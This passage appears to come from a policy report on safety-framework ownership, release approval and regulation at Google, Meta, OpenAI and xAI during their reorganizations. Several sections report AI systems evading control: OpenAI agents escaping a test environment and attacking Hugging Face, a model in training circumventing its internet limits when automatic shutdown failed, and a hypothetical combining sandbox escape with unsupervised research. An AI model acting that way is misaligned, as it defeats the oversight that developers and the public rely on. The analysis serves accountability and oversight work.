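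With this change, some of the safety evidence for Google's release decisions would come from outside the division whose forum makes those decisions. The team studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users and tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which are one of the four risk areas in the framework. In April 2026 Google had added an earlier threshold for that area, to catch models that could contribute to significant harm before they could contribute to severe harm.

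Staff feared losing their independence and their access to the Gemini teams' work. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, they might no longer know the right research questions to ask if they had less access. Google denied that the move would affect its safety programs and said many of its teams work on safety.

Google said the move would bring its responsibility teams closer together. That reason makes more sense if Trust and Safety, which WIRED's report placed in global affairs in early 2024, was still there in 2026. The move would then bring together the two groups that Pichai had put in different divisions in April 2024. They could share test methods, and one manager could see all their findings, but the testers would be further from the model builders.

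Much would depend on how the testers learn about new versions of a model. Google doesn't repeat its full assessment for every version. Under the framework, staff do a shorter check after a further round of training, using factors such as the model's size and its scores on general tests to decide whether its abilities have changed enough to require a full assessment. A tester who works beside the Gemini developers might hear that a new version behaves oddly even though its scores have barely moved, while a tester in global affairs might see only the scores, or might not hear about the version until the developers had decided that no further testing was necessary.

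## Meta's reorganizations and the ownership of its safety framework

Google hasn't listed the members of the forum that approves its models. Meta disclosed even less in its first safety framework, which it published in February 2025, and then reorganized faster than Google did. It split its AI group in May 2025, gathered all its AI teams into Superintelligence Labs in June, divided the lab into four teams in August and cut about 600 jobs there in October. During those months, nobody outside Meta could tell who, if anyone, was responsible for the framework. In April 2026 the company replaced it with a version that names two posts, which made ownership clearer than it had been before the reorganizations.

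### The February 2025 framework

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) started from catastrophes it wanted to prevent, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company or the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill. For each one it described "threat scenarios", meaning essential steps by which someone could use a model to bring the catastrophe about. A model's rating depended on how much it helped with those steps:

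- Moderate: The model gives no significant help, and Meta can release it.
- High: The model gives significant help but doesn't enable anyone to carry out a scenario. Meta limits access to a core research team and doesn't release the model until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- Critical: Someone could carry out a scenario with this model but not without it, and Meta can't reduce that risk enough. Meta stops development and limits access to a few experts.

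Before training a model, staff compared their plans with similar models to predict its abilities. During training, they tested it for the abilities the scenarios required. Meta had no fixed set of tests and relied on experts to decide whether a result was worrying. Before release, staff assessed the remaining risk, and the research or product teams involved reviewed that assessment, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed". "A leadership team" then approved the release or asked for more tests or safeguards.

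Meta didn't disclose who belonged to this leadership team, which division it sat in or whether it was a standing body. According to a footnote, "senior-level decision-makers" would make the final judgement of how much help a model gives. Meta also didn't name anyone as responsible for the framework itself.

That second omission mattered because revising the framework could change a model's rating. If a model seemed to reach the critical level, Meta would pause development and look for remaining obstacles to the catastrophe. It would add any it found to the framework as new threat scenarios and test the model again, and the model's rating could then drop to high. This is reasonable if the obstacles are real. But whoever could add a scenario could in effect restart development, and outsiders didn't know who that was.

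### Four changes in five months

In late May 2025, Meta split its generative AI group in two, according to an internal memo that Axios obtained. Connor Hayes took over AI products. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led the whole group, and Amir Frenkel took over AGI Foundations, the unit that developed Meta's Llama models. FAIR, the older research lab, stayed separate. One aim was to give each group more ownership of its work, which executives also usually promise when they merge divisions.

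Five weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg put all of these groups under Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of the data-labeling company Scale AI. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg was unhappy with Llama 4, which had a lukewarm reception that April, and was ready to rebuild the team from scratch. Wang had sent him a memo arguing that a lab needs a small number of exceptionally talented people. Both men were trying to improve the models, and neither mentioned who approved them.

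On 19 August the lab split into four teams and dissolved AGI Foundations, which was 12 weeks old. According to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Wang himself led TBD Lab, which took over the language models, and Rob Fergus led FAIR. The other two teams handled products and infrastructure.

The October cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab. Wang defended them partly by arguing that smaller teams need fewer conversations, and Meta encouraged the people affected to apply for other jobs in the company. A FAIR researcher who kept their job had been through three restructurings and a round of layoffs in five months, which can cause change fatigue.

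### Where the people behind the framework went

In February 2025, Meta wrote that its safety framework drew on the experience of FAIR and its product teams. Both lost staff that October, while the team training the most capable models lost nobody. The cuts may have removed safety expertise, but neither Meta nor the press has said how many of the 600 people cut had worked on safety evaluations. Many FAIR researchers worked on long-term scientific questions and may never have assessed a model for release.

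Meta moved most of its Responsible AI team to its generative AI group in November 2023. Anyone who stayed in that group would have moved into one of two units in May 2025, come under Wang in June, and joined one of four teams in August. They could have kept running the same tests throughout, but unresolved issues were at greater risk, such as an objection that a tester had raised with a manager who no longer had authority over the model.

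The leaders changed more than the staff did. Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR when Meta published the framework, left in May 2025. In August, Al-Dahle lost the unit that built the Llama models. The framework is equally consistent with two accounts of who was on the unnamed leadership team. If the team consisted of the people running Meta's main AI groups, its most obvious members had left those posts within seven months of the framework's publication. If it consisted of more senior executives, such as Zuckerberg and the chief product officer, Chris Cox, the reorganizations need not have changed it.

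Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR and was Meta's chief AI scientist, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company. His was the best-known departure, but he hadn't run FAIR day to day for years, and Meta gave the chief scientist no stated role in the framework. His leaving is therefore weak evidence of what happened to the framework or who approved Meta's models. It is better evidence of the kind of research Meta wanted.

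### The cuts in the risk organization

In the same week as the cuts in Superintelligence Labs, Meta laid off staff in its risk organization, reportedly more than 100 people. This group, which was separate from the lab, checked new products and features for privacy risks and other harms. Meta had expanded that work after a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance, told staff that Meta needed fewer people because it had replaced many manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process.

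In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. When it cut the jobs in October, it said that its compliance program had matured and that it would keep its standards high.

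The automation therefore covered reviews of privacy and product risk. There is no public evidence that Meta automated its assessment of whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. But the two kinds of review may not be fully separate. The documents NPR saw listed AI safety among the sensitive areas Meta was considering for automation, a label that could cover anything from a chatbot's conversations with teenagers to catastrophic misuse. Meta's 2026 framework also lists a mandatory company-wide risk review of launches among its protections. If that is the process Meta automated, frontier models also go through it before reaching users.

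A questionnaire also works less well for unfamiliar products. A reviewer who talks to the engineers may hear about a risk the questions don't cover, while an automated system depends on the product team to notice and report that its case is unusual.

### A year without a major model

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025 and its next flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026. All four changes came between those releases. The leadership team had no flagship launch to approve during that time, so it could have dissolved in June 2025 and re-formed the following spring without an outsider noticing. Accident investigators worry about this kind of dormant gap, although Meta may have been lucky enough to close it before it mattered.

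The timing of Meta's reorganizations had more to do with its disappointment in Llama 4 than with a careful plan to reorganize between releases. Meta also wasn't entirely between models when it reorganized. In April 2025 it had previewed Behemoth, a larger Llama 4 model still in training, and it later moved on to a new line of models. Any assessment of Behemoth under way in May would have passed through at least two changes of management. Meta hasn't said whether there was such an assessment or who would have finished it.

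Models used inside Meta may also have needed a release decision, because the 2025 framework included internal deployment among the kinds of release staff had to consider. Meta's engineers presumably used some of the models they were building that year.

### The revised framework

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a revised framework on 8 April, 14 months after the original. Meta released Muse Spark the same day and said the model had undergone extensive evaluation under the new framework (Fortune, 2026), so it must have been using at least a draft before publication. It isn't clear which version applied while the model was being trained, or who made the switch.

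The new version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, makes the chief AI officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk accountable. The director is responsible for risk assessments, public reports and updates to the framework. The chief AI officer supervises the director, oversees the whole process and must make sure the director has enough people, money and computing power. Wang was Meta's first chief AI officer, so the main owner of the 2026 framework holds a post that didn't exist when Meta wrote the 2025 one.

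Meta also changed what the framework covers. The Center for AI Policy had criticized the original for addressing only misuse by people and neglecting what AI agents might do. The new version adds loss of control, when people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, and widens the critical level to include dangers that arise while Meta is still developing a model.

The instructions attached to each level are softer. "Do not release" at the high level has become "Deploy with mitigations", and "Stop development" at the critical level has become "Develop with Mitigations". This is partly because Meta now mostly rates a model before adding safeguards, and even the old framework allowed the release of a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. At the critical level, Meta still promises to continue development only if it has completed its assessments and shown that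 its safeguards work. But stopping used to be the stated response, and now it happens only if someone concludes that those conditions haven't been met, so it is more important to know who makes that decision.

### One executive with two jobs

Two passages in the new framework differ on who can approve a model. In the description of the process, either the chief AI officer or the director decides whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In the section on accountability, deployment requires the chief AI officer's approval. The passages are consistent if the director can send a model back for more work but only the chief AI officer can give final approval.

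Suppose the director wants another month of tests on a model and Wang wants to release it. On that reading, the director can ask for the tests, but Wang, as the director's boss, can presumably withdraw the request. Meta gives the director no stated right to take the dispute to the board. The director is in a weaker position than the invented head of safety at Calder, who could at least brief a board committee before Calder reorganized.

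Wang also leads the lab that builds the models. This gives Meta the single, identifiable owner that supporters of consolidation recommend, but also the same conflict of interest that Google has under Koray Kavukcuoglu. According to Witman, Wang told a podcast that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, pulled him aside many times at an executive meeting in late 2025 to warn that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. Li was worried about the next model's quality rather than its safety, but she was warning the person whom Meta would name four months later to approve releases.

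Meta was also developing a protocol that would let employees report violations of the framework confidentially or anonymously, with protection against retaliation. All reports would go to the chief AI officer, the director and an internal governance team. A complaint that Wang had approved a release too early would therefore go to Wang himself, although the governance team would also see it.

### What the 2026 releases disclosed

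Meta has published much more about its testing under the new framework than the old one required. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes the evidence behind the decision to launch and concludes that the remaining risk was acceptable for use in Meta's own AI assistant. The tests found elevated chemical and biological risks, and Meta added safeguards before release, according to PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report*. Meta's follow-up, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, covers a version in which several agents work on a problem together. Meta found that the extra reasoning did not change the model's risk levels.

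Meta's July 2026 report on Muse Spark 1.1 identifies who produced the evidence (Meta, 2026). It lists two teams as authors, one for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment in Superintelligence Labs and one for AI security, and names a researcher as the contact. This model also reached the high level before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. The summary explains the decision with "we therefore release Muse Spark 1.1", so a reader must infer from the framework that "we" included Wang.

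The disclosures around Muse Wonder, a more capable model from October, were less complete at launch. Meta made the model available to developers immediately (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). The model card covered all three areas of catastrophic risk, and Meta again couldn't rule out that, without safeguards, the model would reach the high risk level for chemical and biological misuse. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, quotes Meta as promising a full report with more safety evaluations "soon". The framework requires Meta to publish such a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" but sets no deadline. As with Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, outsiders can't tell whether the company finished the tests before the launch.

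The delay matters for ownership too, because Meta has promised to describe in each report the internal process that recommended the model for release.

Some of the problems with Meta's newest products fall outside the framework's scope. Meta launched a personal agent, also called Muse, in September 2026. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a post by a vice president in Superintelligence Labs, explains the agent's safeguards so that users can judge how far to trust it. According to *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters report, employees were worried two months after the launch that the agent could be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. These are privacy and product risks, the kind that the risk organization used to review by hand. Automating those reviews may not have caused the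 problem. Agents are new enough that Meta may well have had people review this one, and they could have missed the fault. The employees' posts show that some staff were still willing to raise concerns internally after a year and a half of restructuring.

### More restructuring in 2026

Meta kept reorganizing after it published the new framework. By June 2026 it had laid off 8,000 employees and reassigned 7,000 to AI teams, according to Guardian Liberty Voice's *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (2026). The News International's *Meta's top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026) reports that Emily Dalton Smith, who ran the product side of a program to restructure work around AI agents, decided that same month to leave, only months after taking the job. By September, after a year of pushing managers to write code, Meta was asking some engineers in an important AI division whether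 they wanted to manage teams again. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) presents this as a quiet reversal. The change could help safety slightly if it gives testers a manager with time to pursue their objections.

None of these changes is known to have affected the posts named in the framework. Wang was still chief AI officer in late November, according to *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026). He had then held the post for 17 months, longer than any of the structures he replaced had lasted in 2025.

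Meta was also adding safety staff. In May 2026 it advertised for a program manager whose duties would include building and managing safety frameworks (Meta's *Program Manager, MSL Safety & Preparedness* (2026)). In June it hired three founders of Virtue AI, a security startup, and some of their colleagues to strengthen the security of its agents (Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026)). Meta would be unlikely to do this if it wanted its framework to lapse, though new staff can't replace what departing colleagues knew about earlier models.

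### The four questions, before and after

| Question | February 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the safety evidence? | Unnamed staff and outside experts | Mainly safety and security teams, some of them in Superintelligence Labs |
| Who recommends? | The research or product teams involved, with other reviewers as needed | The same kinds of reviewers, in a process run by the Director of Alignment and Risk |
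| Who approves? | An unnamed leadership team | The chief AI officer |
| Who can stop the release? | The leadership team, by withholding approval | The chief AI officer; the director can ask for more tests but probably can't insist on them |

The 2026 answers are better than the 2025 answers in every row, at least for an outsider trying to assign responsibility. This counts against the simplest version of the view that reorganization destroys accountability, but it doesn't show that the reorganizations caused the improvement. Meta could have named the members of its leadership team in February 2025 without moving anyone, and regulators and competitors were pushing developers to disclose more during the same period.

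The table also leaves out Zuckerberg, as does Meta's section on accountability, though as chief executive he can presumably overrule Wang in either direction. That section gives the board oversight of product and regulatory compliance but no stated power to delay a particular release, which OpenAI's board committee has. Even with that power, Meta's directors would be a weak check on Zuckerberg, because he chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes.

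Public evidence doesn't show whether anyone owned the framework throughout the 14 months between its two versions. Someone at Meta evidently worked on it, because the second version is much longer. That person may have held the job the whole time, or may have taken it up after months in which nobody did. Meta hasn't published dated minutes of the leadership team or a record of who approved changes to the framework in 2025, either of which would show which happened.

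A smaller gap in the current arrangement is that Meta names the post of Director of Alignment and Risk but not the person in it. The most likely candidate is Summer Yue, who announced the Muse Spark report and whom press reports describe as the lab's head of alignment. 404 Media's *Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* gives her title in three forms, none of which matches the framework's. The difference may only be a journalist's shorthand. But if Meta abolished the post or gave it to someone else, outsiders might not find out until the next report, if then.

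## OpenAI's merger of safety with research and xAI's absorption into SpaceX

Since 2023, OpenAI has named the bodies that recommend and approve its releases, so an outsider can compare its latest reorganization with a written procedure. In July 2026 it merged safety with research and, by one disputed account, broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, changed ownership instead. It merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over the combined company in February 2026.

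### The July 2026 merger

Mark Chen's memo put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan reports that Heidecke's work had included the evaluations of dangerous abilities, so the people who write much of the release evidence got both a new boss and a new place in the company. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. By mid-August the company was calling her its "head of safety", which may mean the search had ended or may just be a shorter title.

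Glaese can now settle a dispute between the testers and the team training a model, which is quicker than taking it to someone above two separate division heads. But more senior people may never learn that there was a disagreement.

OpenAI had closed safety teams before. It dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and folded the work into its wider research. Jan Leike, one of the team's departing leaders, urged the remaining staff to change the culture (Fortune, 2024). The AGI Readiness team closed that October as its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, Brundage thought OpenAI was not ready for the technology it was trying to build.

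The Preparedness team outlasted both, but it kept changing leaders. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI reassigned the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily operations, and then Candela stepped down.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The two sides agree on most of the new arrangement. Senior staff in existing teams are responsible for the work on catastrophic risk, with different people in charge of biology and cybersecurity. Apparently nobody lost a job, according to Constantin, who relayed the Financial Times report on the change.

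The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, and had not withdrawn the report when OpenAI objected in August. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders for all three subjects in its framework report to Jain. It had not previously named the executive in charge of preparedness work.

Both accounts could describe the same arrangement, because a company can keep a team's name and list of members after giving the members different managers. It matters more for safety whether the members still share a budget and meetings, and whether anyone is responsible for comparing their findings. A simple check would be to ask who is Head of Preparedness, a post that OpenAI listed in its governance framework that May.

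The reason for the change is also unclear. According to Constantin's original article, OpenAI said it was streamlining before an initial public offering. OpenAI's later statement covers reporting lines but does not explain why it made the change.

The reported split came a few weeks after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The timing doesn't show that the attack prompted the split, which OpenAI may have already planned as part of the merger with research. But if the Financial Times is right about the date, the people who assess dangerous cyber abilities were changing managers while the company was still dealing with a failure in their area.

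### Who combines the findings

OpenAI (2023) set up both the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The advisory group still exists, but it may now receive evidence from three places.

Dividing the work by subject suits the current framework in one respect, because the framework has separate thresholds for each subject. Deciding whether a model has reached the "High" threshold in biology mostly takes good biologists. Specialists with their own teams may do this better than a general team covering every subject. If one of these specialists leaves, only one subject loses its leader.

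Leads who each cover one subject may miss dangers that cross subjects. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that a new model can sometimes escape from a sandbox. The self-improvement lead finds that it can run long research projects without supervision, and considers this acceptable because the projects run in a sandbox. Both findings may be correct, and each may fall below the threshold in its own area. Together they mean that the model could carry on AI research outside the company's control.

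Safeguards can similarly depend on the same reviewers. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers can check 300 suspicious conversations a day, and each of the three leads plans for a release assuming that 200 of those checks will go to their own subject. Each plan looks adequate alone, but together they need 600 checks a day, twice what the reviewers can do.

A single team would be more likely to notice either problem, though the old Preparedness team changed leaders so often that it may also have lacked a good overview at times. Under the new arrangement, if Jain misses a problem, the Safety Advisory Group would have to catch it, and the group sees the finished reports when the launch may be close.

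### Who recommends and who can stop a release

Neither the merger nor the reported split changed who has the authority to make decisions under OpenAI's 2025 framework. The decision chain runs from the Safety Advisory Group to the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees both. The Preparedness team is not part of that chain, so disbanding it would weaken the evidence that decision-makers receive but leave their authority unchanged.

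The merger with research could affect the advisory group more. OpenAI calls it a cross-functional group of company leaders in the framework, but describes its members as "internal safety leaders" in a post announcing the 2025 version. The safety teams now report to Glaese. If most members come from those teams, a group meant to be cross-functional would consist largely of people with the same boss, who is also responsible for research. If many come from elsewhere, such as legal or security, the merger matters less.

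OpenAI has held back models since the reorganization. It rated Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity about a month after the reported split. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra around the beginning of October because the model had failed its own safety tests. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had also stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents.

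This is fairly good evidence that someone at OpenAI can still stop a release, but weaker evidence that the new structure works as well as the old one. Astra's rating was a finding in a single subject, so nobody had to combine the work of several leads to reach it. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face, which would have made almost any company more careful for a while. And it is unclear from the cancellation whether the advisory group, the chief executive or someone else made the decision.

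### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

Robinson mainly objects to how OpenAI works, whatever its structure. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) quotes him telling an interviewer that the company's "culture is broken". OpenAI usually releases a model, finds the problems and then fixes them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error". Robinson argues that this method guarantees regular failures, and that the failures grow as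 the models become more capable. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with slow planning and enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

In one of his examples, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access, even though OpenAI had tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack. The monitoring system alerted staff, but it was also supposed to shut the model down automatically and didn't.

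Robinson's argument is closest to the view that commercial pressure causes the harm, since he objects to a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". However, he puts much of the blame on Silicon Valley's self-confidence, which OpenAI would presumably keep even if its competitors slowed down. He also says that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. People from those fields would probably be among the first to ask what could go wrong when a company splits up a safety team.

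In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already announced part of this in August: tighter sandboxes, network access and permissions.

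The reply addresses Robinson's examples better than his main complaint, because OpenAI could do everything on that list and still rush its launches. Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra that same week was a better answer, since OpenAI gave up a launch for safety. Some readers dismissed the essay because they assumed Robinson had made money from OpenAI shares. Wealth may have made it easier for him to resign and speak out, but it doesn't affect whether his description of the company is accurate.

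In the essay, Robinson cites Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had written that rapid progress creates a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. A director who believes this has good reason to use the board's power over releases.

### xAI, X and SpaceX

Unlike the sale of Calder, the invented developer, neither of xAI's deals put a new chief executive over the old one. Musk ran xAI and SpaceX and controlled X, so he could presumably approve or stop a Grok release before and after each deal. This inference from his position doesn't establish whether he makes these decisions himself or what reviews take place first.

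The merger with X gave xAI ownership of the network where Grok publicly answers users. The company can change Grok's behavior there by editing its standing instructions, without training a new model, so a small edit can have the effect of a release. In May 2025, less than two months after the merger, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the instructions without authorization, and it promised new checks to prevent staff from doing this again. The merger was probably not the main cause, since xAI had blamed an employee for another unapproved edit that February, before the merger.

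xAI published its risk framework under its own name, first as a draft in February 2025 and then in a revised version that August. In the draft, it planned to make a particular person responsible for each major area of risk, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This resembles OpenAI's division by subject, and someone would similarly have to combine the findings. Both versions are older than the SpaceX deal, so they can't establish whether anyone at SpaceX now has a formal role in approving Grok. Whether SpaceX inherits xAI's legal duties is a separate question.

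It is harder to identify who has led safety at xAI since SpaceX bought the company. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI in 2023, but an adviser doesn't manage the staff who test models. In January 2026, CNN reported that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left, including the head of product safety. SpaceX bought xAI within weeks. The purchase doesn't explain those earlier departures, but SpaceX took over a safety team that had just lost some of the people who knew its work best.

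Musk has been in charge of xAI throughout, so it has probably had a more stable final decision-maker than Google or Meta. SpaceX's board can formally overrule him, but he controls the company, so its directors would find it hard to insist on a delay he opposed.

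## Whether safety frameworks and laws still bind after a reorganization

When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, xAI had published a risk framework, signed international safety commitments and recently come under California's new law on advanced AI. Whether any of these still binds the company depends on what "bind" means. A regulator can penalize a company for neglecting a legally enforceable duty, but a company that breaks a promise that is only public risks embarrassment, not a penalty. Staff may or may not follow either kind of commitment in practice.

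Most legal duties fall on the company, which keeps them when it moves its teams around because it is still the same legal person. But it can only carry them out through its staff. Suppose one analyst at Calder, the invented developer, writes the risk summary that California requires every three months. If Calder cuts the analyst's job, it still owes the summary but may have nobody writing it. Conversely, testers can keep running a check out of habit after Calder has deleted it from its framework.

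### The rules and whom they cover

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers have extra duties if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. They can meet those extra duties by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also comply in other ways. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, so it has to show compliance by other means.

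*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner.

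New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. The act originally defined large developers by computing power, but an amendment switched to revenue, bringing the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

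| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework review | Every 12 months, or sooner if something has undermined the framework | Every year | Every year |
| After a framework change | Give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it | Publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Same as California |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
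| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| In force | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The EU penalty is for breaking the Act, since the Code has no fines of its own. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% EU penalty would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue. A California penalty would therefore deter such a company mainly through bad publicity or by adding up over many violations.

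The state laws may not last. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want to override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. SB 53 yields to federal law wherever the two conflict. A company could not move or abolish a federal power to block models by merging its divisions, because the government would hold that power.

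### When a promise becomes enforceable

California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and can penalize them if they don't. New York will do the same from January. For example, if Calder's framework promises that a review council will examine every model, and a merger leaves the council without a chair, releasing a model without that review would break the law.

But Calder could avoid the violation by openly weakening the framework first, because neither state sets a minimum standard for how strict a framework must be or who must approve a release. California requires a large developer to describe how it reviews risk assessments before a release and what internal governance it uses to make sure staff follow its processes, but it lets the company decide what those arrangements are.

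OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document to meet their legal obligations, separate from their better-known voluntary policies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, calls this separation unnecessary and welcomes Google's apparent decision not to copy it. If only the compliance document counts as the legal framework, a company might be able to abandon a stricter promise in its voluntary policy without any penalty for noncompliance, though it would still have to avoid materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

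### How the EU Code divides responsibility

The EU Code has the most detailed rules on who does what. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, which divides the management of systemic risk into four jobs:

- Oversight: A board committee or another independent body supervises the whole process.
- Ownership: The executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates.
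- Support and monitoring: Another executive helps with the risk process and checks on it.
- Assurance: An internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the process is adequate.

The Code presumes that a company has defined responsibilities clearly if it fills these jobs in the recommended way. One condition is that the executive who does the monitoring does not also run research or product development. A company can therefore have the single owner that supporters of consolidation want, as long as another senior person checks that owner's work.

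OpenAI's July 2026 merger made Mia Glaese responsible for both research and safety. Under this condition, she could own the risk but could not also be the separate monitor. OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone else. If it hasn't, it loses only the presumption and can still try to show that its responsibilities are clear.

The company must also give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Google's responsibility team feared losing access to the Gemini developers' work when it moved to global affairs. If the team lost that access and needed it to assess systemic risk, the move could conflict with the Code even if every tester kept their job.

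The company's framework must describe this division of responsibility. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has sections on defining responsibilities and allocating resources. Google's public framework covers responsibilities in one sentence that closely follows the Code's wording. Google may have given regulators more detail, because the Code requires companies to give the AI Office the complete framework but lets them publish only a summary.

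### No general duty to report a reorganization

None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to report a reorganization as such. Their closest requirement is that the developer keep certain documents accurate.

Suppose Calder abolishes its head of safety post on 1 May, then approves a revised framework and releases its model on 1 June. Calder must send the new framework to the AI Office by 8 June under the EU Code and, if the change is material, publish it by 1 July under SB 53. The AI Office and the public could both learn of the reorganization after the release. A good regulator might still notice the missing post, but it would have to ask for changes to a model that was already on sale.

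Calder could also take longer to approve the revision, since the five-day EU deadline starts only once Calder approves it. The Code requires an earlier assessment if the company has reason to believe something has materially undermined its framework. The Code's examples include serious incidents and changes in how the company develops models, but not the loss of a safety team. The list isn't exhaustive, so a reorganization could qualify if it left the company unable to follow its process.

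New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming the company, its main owners and three contact people for government inquiries. They will have to renew it every two years, or earlier if ownership of a model changes or the information becomes materially out of date. Replacing a contact person could therefore require a new filing, but abolishing a safety division would not unless one of the contacts worked there.

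### A team moves within the company

Google would owe the same legal duties whether it kept its responsibility team where it was, moved it into global affairs as planned, or cut it entirely.

The deadlines for reporting incidents are more vulnerable. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the person who would have recognized the danger no longer sees the model's logs, the company may discover the incident late, which delays the deadline. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This deadline is harder to escape, because someone at the company may have the facts without understanding them.

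A move can also change an employee's whistleblower protections. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report catastrophic dangers. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a tester whose new job is writing policy papers might no longer qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect reports of legal violations, but a dangerous practice isn't always illegal.

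### One division merges into another

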